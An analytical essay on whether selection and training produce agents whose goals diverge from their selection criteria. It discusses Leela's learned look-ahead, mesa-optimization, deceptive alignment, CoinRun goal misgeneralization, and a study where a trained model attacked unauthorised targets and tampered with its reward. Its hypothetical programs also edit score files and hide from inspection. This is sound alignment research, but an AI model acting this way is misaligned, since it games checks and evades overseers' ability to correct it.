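In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses strange solutions from blind search, such as the evolved radio, to argue that a search can satisfy a formal criterion in a way its user neither expected nor wanted. This bears on the proposal to build powerful AI as a mere tool that finds answers to people's questions. Even if the tool had no goals of its own, its answer might be dangerous to carry out.

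Bird and Layzell tested physical circuits from the start, and the radio waves were already reaching the board, so nothing had confined the circuit. *Superintelligence Now!*, an essay about Bostrom's book published by How We Get To Next, reads too much into the experiment when it treats the circuit as having escaped a simulation, and therefore as a warning that people will fail to contain intelligent machines. The essay describes Bostrom's mention of the radio as a passing reference.

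A more serious objection is that finding a loophole doesn't show that a program has a goal. Sims's creatures had no representation of their score, let alone a desire to raise it. They fell over because selection had kept bodies that fell. Ofria's organisms didn't intend to hide their abilities either. Their code stopped copying in response to certain inputs, and organisms with that code survived.

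This objection is correct, but it does not affect Bostrom's argument about tools or premise 3, which is about the selection process, not what its products want. It does show that these cases can't establish premises 4 and 5, which concern agents and what they pursue. In particular, specification gaming differs from goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

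The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to judge, because its language model could read the task and the instruction to leave the markers alone. The agent may have removed the markers to defeat the check, or only as a side effect of tidying the records. The same change put the records into a more structured format, as a programmer might, and the agent could not see the checking code. The published change is consistent with both explanations, and selection would have favoured it in either case.

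## When a selected program counts as an agent

Premise 4 is that some products of a selection process are agents, meaning that they choose actions based on what they predict those actions will cause. One clear example would establish the premise as worded, but the rest of the argument requires more than that, because an agent that can only move chess pieces isn't dangerous.

### What the definition requires

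Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* explains what it means for an AI to "aim" for something using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue calculates what each of its possible moves might lead to, and the more likely a plan is to end in checkmate, the more likely Deep Blue is to follow it. Karnofsky calls this "aiming" for checkmate, a term he hopes sounds less human than "goal" or "motivation".

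Under this definition, a program counts as an agent if it predicts something about the results of its options and that prediction settles which option it takes. An experimenter can test for both by changing only the prediction. For example, if an engineer altered Deep Blue's search so that it wrongly reported that a certain move would lose the queen, Deep Blue would normally avoid that move. The definition doesn't require feelings. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, points out that Deep Blue had no passion for chess, yet an early version played a pawn sacrifice that Kasparov called "a wonderful and extremely human move".

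The process that produces an agent need not be an agent itself. Muller's environment keeps the highest-scoring programs without predicting which will win. A selection process can include an agent, such as the breeder in horse breeding, and the language model in AlphaEvolve may well predict which changes will help, but scoring and copying involve no prediction.

A product also isn't an agent just because selection has fitted it to a purpose. Thompson's circuit tells two tones apart extremely well, and its strange wiring makes sense only given that task. But the circuit has no options to compare, because its output voltage just goes up or down depending on which tone arrives.

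Ordinary speech causes a further confusion, because people say things like "the thermostat wants the room to be warm." Dennett calls the strategy behind such remarks the *intentional stance*. It means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. This works very well on chess programs. An opponent who assumes that the program wants to win can often guess its reply without having seen its code. Kasparov did something similar when he beat the early version of Deep Blue in 1996. He tried to give it nothing concrete to calculate towards, and If Anyone Builds It quotes his explanation: "I could figure out its priorities and adjust my play."

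The stance can predict what a system does without describing how it works. Dennett tells of a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark fitted the program's play, but nothing in the program represented that idea. Dennett would not dismiss the remark as a figure of speech, because he thinks having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. He may be right about beliefs, but the mechanism still matters for premise 4 because it affects what a program does on unfamiliar boards.

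### From a table of moves to a robot

A program would play chess perfectly if it looked up every move in a table that listed the best move for each position. Nobody could build the full table, because there are more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions, but endgame databases do something similar for positions with few pieces. The program would not be an agent, because it would look up each move without predicting anything. Whoever filled in the table would have had to work out the consequences of the moves, but they would have finished before the game began.

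This program would be indistinguishable from a perfect planner in any series of games under the normal rules, but a change of rules would expose the difference. If the players agreed that whoever loses the king wins, a programmer could adapt a searching program by reversing how it scores the end of the game, but this program's table would be nearly useless.

Lehman and colleagues describe a case that is harder to classify. Researchers evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of food. An organism could sense food beneath it and whether it needed to turn, but not the end of the trail. It gained points by reaching more of the trail and lost points by stepping off. The researchers therefore expected even the best organism to take one step too many and incur a small penalty. In one run, an organism got a perfect score because it had evolved a step counter and stopped after a fixed number of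 steps, exactly where the trail ended.

By this definition, this organism has a well-adapted reflex and is not an agent. Its counter carried information about the trail, and it used that information to act, but it did not compare stopping with going on or represent what either would lead to. Selection had set the count at which it stopped by keeping organisms that stopped in the right place. On a longer trail, it would presumably have stopped at the same count with food still ahead.

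A program that searches ahead meets the definition of an agent, at least while it plays, because it picks the move with the best predicted result. The evolved checkers player and AlphaZero are therefore both agents. But people wrote the search in both programs, so they are rather weak evidence that selection produces agents.

A robot that plans in the physical world may use much the same method as the chess program. To put a box on a shelf, it could predict where the box would end up after each of several movements and choose a movement that gets it onto the shelf. The two differ mainly in the scope of their predictions. The chess program's predictions cover only the board, not the room, the power supply or the person across the table.

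In Karnofsky's example in Cold Takes, an assistant with a web browser and limited use of a bank account is told to buy a great TV for a great price. Its "moves" include writing to people and running code, so a plan for getting a good price might include deceiving someone. The danger comes from how broad its options and predictions are. Premise 4 is much easier to defend for an agent as narrow as a chess program than for one like this assistant.

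### Evolved search algorithms

In the chess programs described so far, evolution adjusted evaluations or search settings. Hauptman and Sipper (2007), in *Evolution of an efficient search algorithm for the mate-in-N problem in chess*, evolved the search itself. In a mate-in-N problem, the solver must find a move that forces checkmate within N moves, however the opponent replies. They used genetic programming, which breeds new programs by recombining and randomly changing parts of existing ones. On the hardest problems, the evolved algorithms examined 47 percent fewer positions than Crafty, the engine that David and colleagues later used as an opponent.

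In an award entry for this work, Hauptman and Sipper stress that earlier experiments had evolved only parts of a search. In their work the whole search could evolve, including the decision of when to search and when to rely on chess knowledge.

The evolved programs are a good example for premise 4 because they choose a move by what will follow from it. This is less surprising than it may sound, because the experimenters set out to evolve game-tree search, and solving a mate-in-N problem practically requires considering the opponent's replies. Counting positions also leaves out how long a program spends on each one. Blind variation can evidently produce an efficient search when people aim for one, but it would take different evidence to show whether search also appears when nobody aims for it.

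### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero's neural network without its search. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Given a position, it produces a probability for every legal move in a single pass, which is enough for a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. The researchers wanted to know whether the network relies only on patterns in the current position or also represents moves it would make later.

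Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning first move. They discarded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left 22,500. They counted each side's moves separately, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Leela has a separate set of numbers for each square. They reasoned that if Leela looks ahead, information about the rook's future move might be stored at h4.

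To test this they used *activation patching*, which replaces some of the numbers inside a network partway through its calculation. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, chosen because the alteration had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network. They then copied the numbers for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. They measured the damage by how far the log odds of the correct move fell, where

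log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

and p is the probability that the network gives to the move. Patching the square where the third move lands, in layer 10, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. That would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The researchers also found the most important of the 61 squares that were neither altered nor the destination of the first or third move. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which takes 50 percent to about 37.

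Jenner and colleagues next looked for how this information reaches the decision. Networks of this type contain *attention heads*, components that pass information between squares. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the destination of the third move back to the destination of the first. They set that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

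Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. A "knight head", for instance, connects squares a knight's move apart. The researchers blocked information leaving the third move's destination, but only in heads that matched the piece making that move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to use these heads to compute what the piece could do after arriving there.

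Finally, the experimenters trained a *probe*, a small program, to predict the third move from the network's internal numbers. It identified the move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent with a network that had random parameters. The interventions matter more than the probe, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its choice. Disturbing the network's representation of a future move changed its preference for the present move. That is close to the test for an agent, and nobody had programmed the network to look ahead.

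Jenner and colleagues acknowledge most of the finding's limits themselves. They followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. They chose difficult tactical puzzles, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also explain in an appendix that the network learned by imitating the results of a search that used an earlier network. The network's look-ahead may therefore be a compressed copy of the look-ahead that people had programmed into that search.

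### Predictions that do not decide the move

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for later moves in the same network and found signs of the fifth and, much more weakly, the seventh. The attention head in layer 12 also mattered for these moves, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at several distances. But the results varied greatly with the type of position. Patching the destination of the fifth move had a strong effect for some patterns of moves and almost none for others.

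Cruz also reports that the network considers more than one line of play. Disturbing the squares that matter for one line often made it choose another, though the test used only 609 puzzles. This partly fills the gap that Jenner and colleagues left, since choosing by predicted results normally involves comparing options.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, identified the move that the network would rank first if its calculation ended at each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle or late layer, but the final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 such "forgotten puzzles", nearly half of which end in checkmate. The network had usually replaced a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one.

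The network still looked ahead in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests, they found that it represented future moves much as before, though the effects were somewhat smaller. Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, also predicts the result of the game, and in 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles it predicted a better result after the correct move than after the move it chose.

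The researchers suspected that a general preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. To check, they adjusted the numbers in a late layer so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let it solve 519 more, but it failed 129 that it had previously solved. Caution is probably sensible in most games, but the network seems to apply it even when it has found a forced win.

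A program is an agent only if its predictions determine what it does, and in the forgotten puzzles they didn't. The same network can therefore choose its move by look-ahead in one position and by habit in the next. Agency in a trained network seems to be a matter of degree, and finding a planning mechanism inside one does not establish that the mechanism controls the network's behavior.

Leela is also no longer the only example. Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who identified planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Bush and colleagues studied model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards without a built-in model for planning ahead. Their result is therefore better evidence than Leela that training can produce planning without a planner to imitate.

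### Strong chess without explicit search

A network can also play very good chess without search, which suggests that selection may not need agents. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, producing 15.3 billion estimates. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to reproduce these estimates from the position and the move. To play, the network estimates the value of every legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate.

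The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was only 2299, so the grandmaster label depends a good deal on the opponents. The network can't have been a simple lookup table, because it had to reproduce about 57 estimates for every parameter. It solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data.

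Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament that included versions of other programs with and without search. The figures below for AlphaZero and Leela without search are for the part of the network that predicts the outcome of the game, which played better than the part that suggests moves.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with search |
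|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | – | 95.4% | – |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 (50 milliseconds per move) | – | 2711 | – | 99.8% |

Search added 478 Elo points to AlphaZero's rating and 440 to Leela's. By the Elo formula, a player with a 440-point lead is expected to score about 93 percent against the weaker player. A process that selects for wins would therefore strongly favour look-ahead if it were available and time allowed. But the network trained on Stockfish's estimates shows that a program can keep much of the benefit without explicitly calculating any continuation.

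It is hard to say whether this network is an agent. It predicts how well each move will turn out and chooses by that prediction, so it technically meets the definition. But it outputs only a chance of winning and doesn't describe what will happen. If the goal changed from winning to keeping both knights, those numbers would be little help, while a program that predicts positions could score them differently. Jenner and colleagues also raise the possibility that the network looks ahead internally, because it resembles Leela's network in design and strength. A lack of explicit search is therefore weak evidence against planning.

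### Whether selection favours planning

The main argument that selection favours agents is that a planning program can be compact. Suppose a robot has to tidy 20 objects, each of which can be in any of 50 places. There are 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴, possible arrangements, and no program could store a separate reaction to each. A planner needs only a rule for what happens when the robot moves an object, a way to recognise a tidy room, and a search method. It can also handle arrangements that never came up during selection.

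The comparison is a little unfair, because a separate reaction to every arrangement is the worst alternative to planning. A program can instead respond to features that many situations share. The rule "pick up the nearest object that is out of place" might tidy the room in every case without any look-ahead. Ruoss and colleagues' network is a far more elaborate example, since it handles positions that were not in its training data by using what they have in common with positions that were.

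Planning also takes time on every decision. With 38 legal moves in a typical chess position, looking four plies ahead without shortcuts means examining 38⁴, or about two million, positions, while a stored reaction takes one step. If the environment hardly varies, the extra work gives no advantage for selection to favour. The evolved step counter got a perfect score on its trail, so a planner could not have scored higher.

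Planners are also hard for blind selection to find. A planner has to predict results, score them and act on the scores, and each of these abilities may be useless without the others, whereas reflexes can improve one at a time. That may be why people have so often written the search themselves and left the evaluation to evolution. Gradient descent probably has less trouble finding planners, and the look-ahead in Leela's network is consistent with that.

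Karnofsky assumes in Cold Takes that developers will keep pushing AI systems to be more autonomous, creative and effective in novel situations. He argues that this would favor systems that work out how to reach a result over systems that repeat fixed procedures. This seems right, though it depends on what developers ask for. It also means that premises 2 and 4 support each other, because reflexes are less likely to be enough when people select for more general competence.

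### Services that need not be agents

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, doubts that general competence must take the form of an agent. He thinks people borrow too much from biology when they imagine advanced AI as a single mind with purposes. AI developers produce systems that perform tasks, and Drexler expects such services to multiply until they cover almost everything people want done, including the development of new services. One of his examples is a translation system, which might become far better than any human translator while doing nothing except translating.

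In Drexler's view, an agent is one kind of product among many, and general capability belongs to the whole collection. He denies that the collection would act as a single agent. He also distinguishes a system trained by rewards from one that seeks them, a distinction that fits Sims's falling creatures well.

This is a serious objection to the idea that powerful AI *must* be an agent, but premise 4 claims only that some products of selection are. Drexler accepts that individual services can be agents, that advanced services could help people build dangerous agents, and that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging. Some services also seem to call for agents. Getting a refund from an airline, unlike translating a letter, might require a plan for changing something in the world. Customers will want both kinds of service, so Drexler's view is a better reason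 to expect fewer and narrower agents than to expect none.

### Goals without drives

The philosopher Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that the word "goal" covers two very different things. Animals have lasting drives that hold across situations and come with a deep urge to stay alive, while software has narrow targets that depend on context and involve no sense of self. A language model does nothing when nobody is using it. Boudry extends an argument from an earlier paper with Simon Friederich, and thinks that people who warn about AI attribute to it the animal drives that make a rival dangerous.

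Boudry illustrates this with deception. A moth whose wings imitate something else doesn't know what it is doing, but the genes for the pattern spread because it fools predators. He argues that this feedback gives the genes an interest in the deception. A language model in use has no such stake, since its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. He quotes Drexler's remark that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and not on whole systems struggling to survive.

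That remark does not describe all the software considered so far. A program in the Chessiverse leaves offspring only if it scores well, so by Boudry's own standard it has something like a stake in its games. He would probably answer that such programs are domesticated, since a person sets the test. Dogs are domesticated and still have drives of their own, but they inherited those drives from wolves, whereas an evolved chess program has no wild ancestors to inherit drives from.

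Boudry also criticises the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, for defending talk of AI systems' drives as "useful and predictive". This defence again relies on the intentional stance. He is right that the usefulness of such talk does not show that a system has one coherent set of drives. But that leaves open whether it does, and interventions like those on Leela's network are a better way to find out.

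The definition of an agent requires much less than Boudry's description of an animal. Deep Blue had no stake in survival and did nothing between games, but during a game it reliably found moves that led to checkmate. Karnofsky's assistant could likewise send a seller a false message because it predicted that this would lower the price, without caring whether anyone copied the assistant itself. Boudry might call this only the appearance of deception, but the seller would still be misled.

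Boudry's distinction is therefore compatible with premise 4, but it means we can't infer that something wants to live just because it is an agent. He allows that natural selection in the wild might produce systems that want to live after millions of rounds of reproduction. In agents made any other way, a tendency to protect themselves would need another source, such as their plans for reaching their goals.

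## Why an evolved agent's goal can differ from what it was selected for

To act, an agent needs both predictions and a way to rank the predicted results. Premise 5 is that the fitness function does not determine this ranking. A selection process cannot distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour in every case it tests.

### Four goals with the same score

Suppose a selection process breeds chess programs that search ahead. The loser of a game sends a resignation message at checkmate and never earlier, and a referee program then adds one point to the winner's total in a file. Any other result scores nothing. Four of the programs search equally well but have different goals. Program A tries to win under whatever rules apply, B tries to produce mating patterns, C tries to make its opponent resign, and D tries to raise its total in the file.

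During selection the programs can only move pieces, and checkmate is the only way to achieve any of these goals. All four therefore choose the same moves, and their totals differ only by luck. Their choices diverge when someone puts them in a new situation. One of the situations below involves stalemate, normally a draw, in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move.

| Goal | Opponent never resigns, even at checkmate | New rule: causing stalemate wins | Program can edit the score file |
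|---|---|---|---|
| A: win | Gives mate | Takes a stalemate if it comes first | Plays chess |
| B: produce mating patterns | Gives mate | Passes up the stalemate | Plays chess |
| C: make the opponent resign | Puts off mate and keeps capturing pieces | Passes up the stalemate | Plays chess |
| D: raise the recorded score | Gives mate | Takes a stalemate if it comes first | Edits the file |

Bayes' theorem shows how little the original games reveal about which program the breeder has:

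P(A | results) / P(D | results) = [P(results | A) / P(results | D)] × [P(A) / P(D)].

Since A and D play the same moves, the first ratio on the right is 1. Someone who thought A three times as likely as D beforehand should still think so after a million games. The odds depend entirely on how readily the process produces each kind of program, which may depend on how simple the goal is or how few changes are needed to reach it.

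The goal can also drift under blind variation. If a mutation gives one program in a population of 30 goal C instead of goal A, the mutant has no advantage or disadvantage, so there is about a 1 in 30 chance that its descendants will eventually replace all the others by luck.

Better tests can remove some of the candidates. If one game in fifty is against an opponent who never resigns, a season of 1,000 games includes 20 such games. If the programs normally win half their games, C will score about 10 points fewer than the others. Luck typically moves a program's total by about 16 points, so C might survive a season or two, but not many. These games won't remove D, because D's goal is the number used for selection. The breeder could inspect the file and discard any program that edits it, but D would then leave the file alone whenever it predicted an inspection.

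Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, generalises this in its behavioral selection model. Under this model, an AI will tend to have motives that lead to behaviour that causes training to keep those motives. Researchers have very different theories of what a powerful AI would want, from high reward to some almost arbitrary long-term aim. All of these motives fit the model, because each can produce high-scoring behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection, which might change its motives after selection.

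### Learned optimizers

The best-known statement of the argument is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through plans or outputs for ones that do well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. A trained network might resemble the cap or the designer. If it resembles the designer, it is a *learned optimizer*, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. Their "mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below" and is unrelated to Minsky's flat-topped hills.

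Training looks for programs that score well. On some tasks a program that searches through options will score well, so training may find one. Such a program needs an objective to rank its options, but the programmers don't write this objective. It is whatever happened to produce good scores. After training, the program's actions depend on its own objective, not the one the programmers wrote to score it. If conditions change so that the two objectives require different actions, the program will follow its own.

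Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes where every door is red. The programmers reward it according to the first of these objectives, but during training the second gives exactly the same rewards:

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise.

In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might go to a door or to a red object. Its skill at navigating mazes carries over in either case. This makes a wrong goal potentially worse than ordinary incompetence, since an agent that got lost would achieve little.

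They also describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a learned optimizer understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other end. Such an agent is similar to program D but more worrying, because it could do well in every test it recognised as a test.

All of this shows only that an evolved agent's goal could differ from what it was selected for. Hubinger and colleagues write that the conditions under which training produces learned optimizers are very poorly understood, and that it may be feasible to prevent them. They also assume that a program that searches will have a coherent objective, though they admit that this is unclear. The forgotten puzzles give a reason to doubt it. Leela's network often represented the winning line and then chose a quieter move, which suggests that it does not have a single coherent objective.

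Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, warned in 2008, before the current terminology existed, that evolved code may do something other than what its makers asked for, even if it does what they asked in the circumstances they tested. His earlier *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives directed evolution as an example of a method that doesn't keep its target fixed. That is a fair description of the drift from A to C, in which the programs' goals change while the fitness function stays the same.

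### What evolution favoured and what people want

Humans are the usual example of agents whose goals differ from what they were selected for. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Biologists measure this by *inclusive genetic fitness*, which counts a person's own offspring and her effect on her relatives' reproduction, with closer relatives given more weight. Yet people value food, friendship and music for their own sake, and many use contraception to have sex without having children.

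In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why evolution didn't produce people who care only about fitness. They would seem to have an advantage, since they would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets became bad for them. He answers that no brain contained the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. An early animal could not have worked out that eating fat in autumn leads to offspring the following summer. But genes could make fat taste good, and animals that liked it left more descendants. When animals evolved the ability to plan far ahead, they used it to get what already felt rewarding. Adding planning to the existing rewards took far fewer changes than replacing them with an abstract concept would have.

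For most of human history, wanting sex and wanting descendants led to much the same behaviour, so selection could not sharply distinguish between them. Wanting sex was also much easier for evolution to produce.

Some writers dispute that the human case shows a mismatch. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was a success by evolution's measure because it enormously increased the number of humans. If intelligent species commonly stopped reproducing, there should be traces of earlier ones that died out this way, such as the ruins of their cities. The absence of such traces is weak evidence, because humans are the only species known to have built cities, and they have had reliable contraception for only a few generations. A comment on *The evolution argument sucks* seems more accurate in saying that people reproduce far better than chance would predict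 but far worse than they could, and that whether to call this aligned is a matter of interpretation.

Premise 5 doesn't depend on that interpretation, because it concerns what agents pursue, not how well they score. A couple who have three children because they love children raise their fitness without aiming to.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* objects that evolution selected for particular traits, such as caring for infants, and that people still have them. On this view, fitness measures how strongly selection acts on a trait and is not itself the target. If AI training works similarly, AIs should be much more likely to do what training selected them to do.

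This objection usefully corrects the idea that evolution had a purpose which people betrayed. But it does not refute premise 5, because it implies that selection preserves whatever traits earned points, and caring about the points need not be one of them. B and C also kept the traits that selection favoured. The objection matters more for judging how bad the consequences are likely to be. If AIs keep the particular habits that training rewarded, and those habits are good, a difference between their goals and the score may do little harm.

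### An agent that ran past the coin

Experiments on neural networks avoid some of these difficulties because the experimenters know exactly what they rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first deliberate demonstrations of goal misgeneralization.

In their main test, Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The network earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. A computer generated the levels, so the network could not succeed by memorising a few of them. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

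The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. CoinRun therefore tests premise 5 rather than premise 3, unlike Sims's falling creatures, whose score rewarded the wrong thing.

Someone looking only at the success rate could have missed the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, that got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. An agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them on its way across a level, and the trained agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

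It is hard to say what the agent was pursuing instead. Langosco and colleagues' system had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward would follow. In tests on 950 images, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got that far. One training process with one reward had apparently taught the critic to value the wall and the actor to go right, and neither had learned to value the coin.

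In another test, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in its training could have settled whether the goal was defined by colour or shape. In a further maze, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, but when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent treated them as if they were valuable in themselves, going out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

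Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere in a new level. The problem was harder to fix in a maze with cheese in one corner. Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped using location as a guide. Both fixes also depend on somebody thinking to move the coin or the cheese. CoinRun's designers had intended it as a test of how well agents cope with new levels, yet by default the coin was always at the right-hand end.

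*CoinRun* (2023) reports another approach, in which an agent kept learning in the new levels without rewards there. In some situations where the ordinary agent got stuck, this agent went back for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of ability. They compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. On the first explanation it is pursuing some reward R, and on the second it is a "device" d that follows fixed rules:

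p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible rewards

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible devices.

Here η is the probability one gives to each reward or device before seeing the path. If the system earns little reward but the first total is larger on average, it has misgeneralized its goal. In a tiny grid world, this method gave a 99.99 percent probability that a system heading for the old location of its target was pursuing a goal. For a system that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was about 7 percent. The sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger environments.

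This test measures only behaviour, so a system can pass it without being an agent in the sense of premise 4. A reflex to run right would explain most of what happened in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate learned optimizers. It does show that training with a correct reward can produce skilful behaviour directed at the wrong thing. Agents that plan are probably not immune to this, but the CoinRun results don't establish that.

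### A language model trained on tasks with loopholes

Newer evidence comes from much more capable systems. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a language model about as large as the Opus models of the AI company Anthropic. They used reinforcement learning on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew had loopholes, to see what a real training run might produce if a company made little effort to find and close them.

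The model learned to exploit the loopholes, which is ordinary specification gaming, but it also behaved badly in situations unlike its training. In simulated security exercises, it attacked systems outside the permitted targets to get the answers, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The version the researchers started from never made unauthorised attacks. In its written reasoning, the trained model repeatedly expressed a strong wish to satisfy whatever was grading it.

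This is the closest case so far to program D. Qi and colleagues conclude that the model appears to seek reward on its current task. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond that task. It seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader or no harmful way to get a high score. Tests of ordinary conduct would therefore have missed the problem, just as ordinary games would not reveal D.

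Unlike CoinRun's training, the training in this experiment did separate an honest model from a cheating one, and it favoured cheating because cheating scored higher. But the 80 environments did not determine how far the cheating would extend. A habit of exploiting loopholes in programming tasks and a general willingness to do anything for a high grade would have earned similar rewards, and the model ended up closer to the general willingness. Since the researchers had chosen the environments for their loopholes and simulated the exercises, the result does not show how often this happens in normal training. But Anthropic, assessing real security incidents that involved its models, reported that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

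"Seeking reward" may also be too narrow a description. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least as plausible as a desire for reward itself, and that they carry different risks. In the chess example, one program might want a high number in the file, while another might want to be kept by the breeder. They would behave alike until someone offered to raise the number of a program that was about to be erased anyway, an offer only the first program would value.

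### Whether evolution is a guide to gradient descent

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think the human case is a good guide to what AI training will do. Their web page *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* compares trained AIs to squirrels. Squirrels whose ancestors had an urge to hide nuts survived more winters, but a squirrel can want to hide nuts without needing to know anything about winter. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent also strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves performance, whether or not the programmer intended it. They think this is partly why language models flatter their users. Being helpful and getting users to say that one is helpful fit the training data equally well, and they believe current models are mostly learning the second.

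Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that evolution and AI training have different structures. Evolution selected genomes, which build brains that then learn for a lifetime. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that evolution makes. The genome supplies the brain's rewards but doesn't otherwise control what the brain learns from them. AI developers, by contrast, mostly train one large network directly, and can watch what it does and step in. Pope argues that to repeat evolution's result, a developer would have to build a second learner inside the first, give it rewards that left out human values, let it learn billions of times more than the outer process, and leave it completely unsupervised.

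Pope also denies that contraception is a case of a trained system meeting new conditions. Modern people learn their values in the modern world, from the rewards they receive there. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore the products of two different training runs, and differences between them don't show what one trained system will do when its surroundings change. Pope thinks the learning within a human life is a much better comparison.

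This argument seems right about contraception, and it considerably weakens humans as an example. But selection for fitness still produced the genes that built the reward system, and the people who learned from that system still don't pursue fitness.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's broader conclusion that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI. Explaining why something happened in one case doesn't make that case worthless as evidence. If it did, we would have to discard almost every historical comparison. A reply in the discussion below the post is that two situations can look alike but have completely different causes. Pope's example is an imaginary car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn nothing from its crashes. The example works only if Pope has identified the whole cause of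 the mismatch between human goals and what evolution selected for. If part of the cause was that evolution kept whatever worked and was easy to find, gradient descent may do the same.

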